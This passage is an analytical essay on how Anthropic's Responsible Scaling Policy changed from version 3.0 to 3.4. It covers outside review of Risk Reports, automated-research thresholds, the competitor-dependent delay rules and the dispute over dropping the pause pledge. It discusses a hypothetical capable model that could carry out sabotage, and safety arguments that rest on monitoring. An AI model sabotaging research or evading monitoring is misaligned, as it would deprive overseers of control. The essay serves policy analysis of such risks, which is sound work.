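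Version 3.0 also provides for outside experts to judge the substance of the argument, which the annual compliance review does not do. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and reasons to be candid. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic gives them a report redacted only where the law requires, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risk.

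This review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's summary in the company column omits the condition about redactions, which makes the requirement sound broader than the detailed rule. In February, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require a review but that it was already running pilots. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

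A reviewer who thought the absence of interpretability evidence made the argument unsound could say so publicly, but could not veto Anthropic's decision to proceed.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

The interpretability clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is identical to the one in version 3.0. However, the threshold beside it changed, which changed the point at which the clause applies.

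Version 3.0 kept the old AI R&D-5 measure of two years of progress in one year. Version 3.1 replaced it with either models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. In version 3.4, that rate must also be at least double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

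The difference can be large, because doubling the rate means squaring the yearly factor. Suppose the fastest sustained pace had been 9-fold a year, that progress without AI would since have slowed to 3-fold, and that AI tools kept it at 9-fold. Under version 3.1, that counts as a doubling, because 9 is 3 squared. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year. Anthropic deliberately excluded AI that only makes up for a slowdown, but such AI might do as much research as AI that speeds up progress, and have as many opportunities for sabotage.

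By version 3.4, Anthropic had renamed the sabotage row "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing its recommendations. It had also tightened some rules on checking Risk Reports and loosened others. The Trust has its new say over outside review, and Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version. But a promise to ask for internal feedback replaced the requirement for "separate internal reviewers", and different outside reviewers may now read different sections, as long as someone reads each one. Splitting the work makes sense for a report that covers both biology and AI research, but it would be better for one reviewer to see the whole of an argument about a model's goals, because a weakness in the evidence about training may matter only if the monitoring is also weak.

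### A model with no interpretability evidence

Suppose Anthropic concludes, under version 3.0, that a new model can automate the work of large research teams, and uses it internally as an autonomous researcher. The model behaves well in tests and Anthropic monitors it closely, but nobody has studied its internals.

Anthropic has then failed to carry out one of its plans, but the policy does not require it to stop using the model or training a stronger one. Anthropic must publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days of deciding that the model needs covering, and must state in the next Risk Report whether the argument about the model's goals meets the industry recommendation. If Anthropic heavily redacts that report, an outside reviewer will examine it.

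Whether Anthropic has to delay depends on its competitors, under the rules in Appendix A of the policy.

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic must do if it lacks a strong argument |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has the argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | Delay until its own protections match theirs |
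| At least one competitor has such a model, or soon will, without a strong argument | No delay required |
| Not enough information to tell | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Any delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument or matches its competitors, and neither condition mentions interpretability. The model is too capable for Anthropic to argue that it could not carry out sabotage, so the argument would have to rest on monitoring and behaviour. Interpretability might be the best way to complete that argument, but Anthropic could meet the same standard by other means, or decide that it already had.

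Under version 2.2, the same model would have been past AI R&D-4, and Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case. Under version 3.4, after the Roadmap goal was retired, Anthropic would no longer have a dated interpretability goal to report as missed.

Anthropic may already have activated the part of the policy on automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, relays a *Financial Times* report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The evidence is thin, because an AI system wrote the article from the headline and introduction of the newspaper's story, and it does not establish that this was the part on automated research.

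### The dispute over the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 omits this sentence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

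Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worried in their GovAI commentary that the change had made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They doubted that a Risk Report that disclosed a high risk but justified deployment would have the same effect. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding any transparency. Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. The grading of the interpretability goal supports this objection.

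They still took a fairly positive view. The old pledge had an escape clause in case of dangerous competitors, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. As they saw it, the company could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because a company that must pause at a threshold has an incentive not to admit that it has reached one. They also pointed out that Anthropic had kept its existing protections.

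Their argument is convincing about a general pledge to pause, but it does not cover everything Anthropic gave up. They themselves thought Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. An affirmative case about goals would fit well among these. Anthropic had already written two when its policy did not require them, and promising to write a case is much less demanding than promising to stop until the case succeeds.

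Others were less forgiving. In the autumn, thezvi reported an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of a federal AI bill. One of Calvin's complaints was that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Those decisions are evidence about Anthropic's character, but they do not replace a rule about what the company must do in future.

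In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In Appendix A, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover.

Anthropic did something similar in November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reported that Amodei had announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to strengthen its security and the alignment of its models, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same essay as announcing a pause in general releases. That is a different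 measure, because a company can hold back a product while training its successor.

The delay weakens the claim that version 3.0 left Anthropic unwilling to slow down. It also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, because the company unilaterally accepted a delay that Amodei called substantial in an industry where the leading American firms are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it. Amodei wanted more than company discretion, and called for legislation that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models with unacceptable risks.
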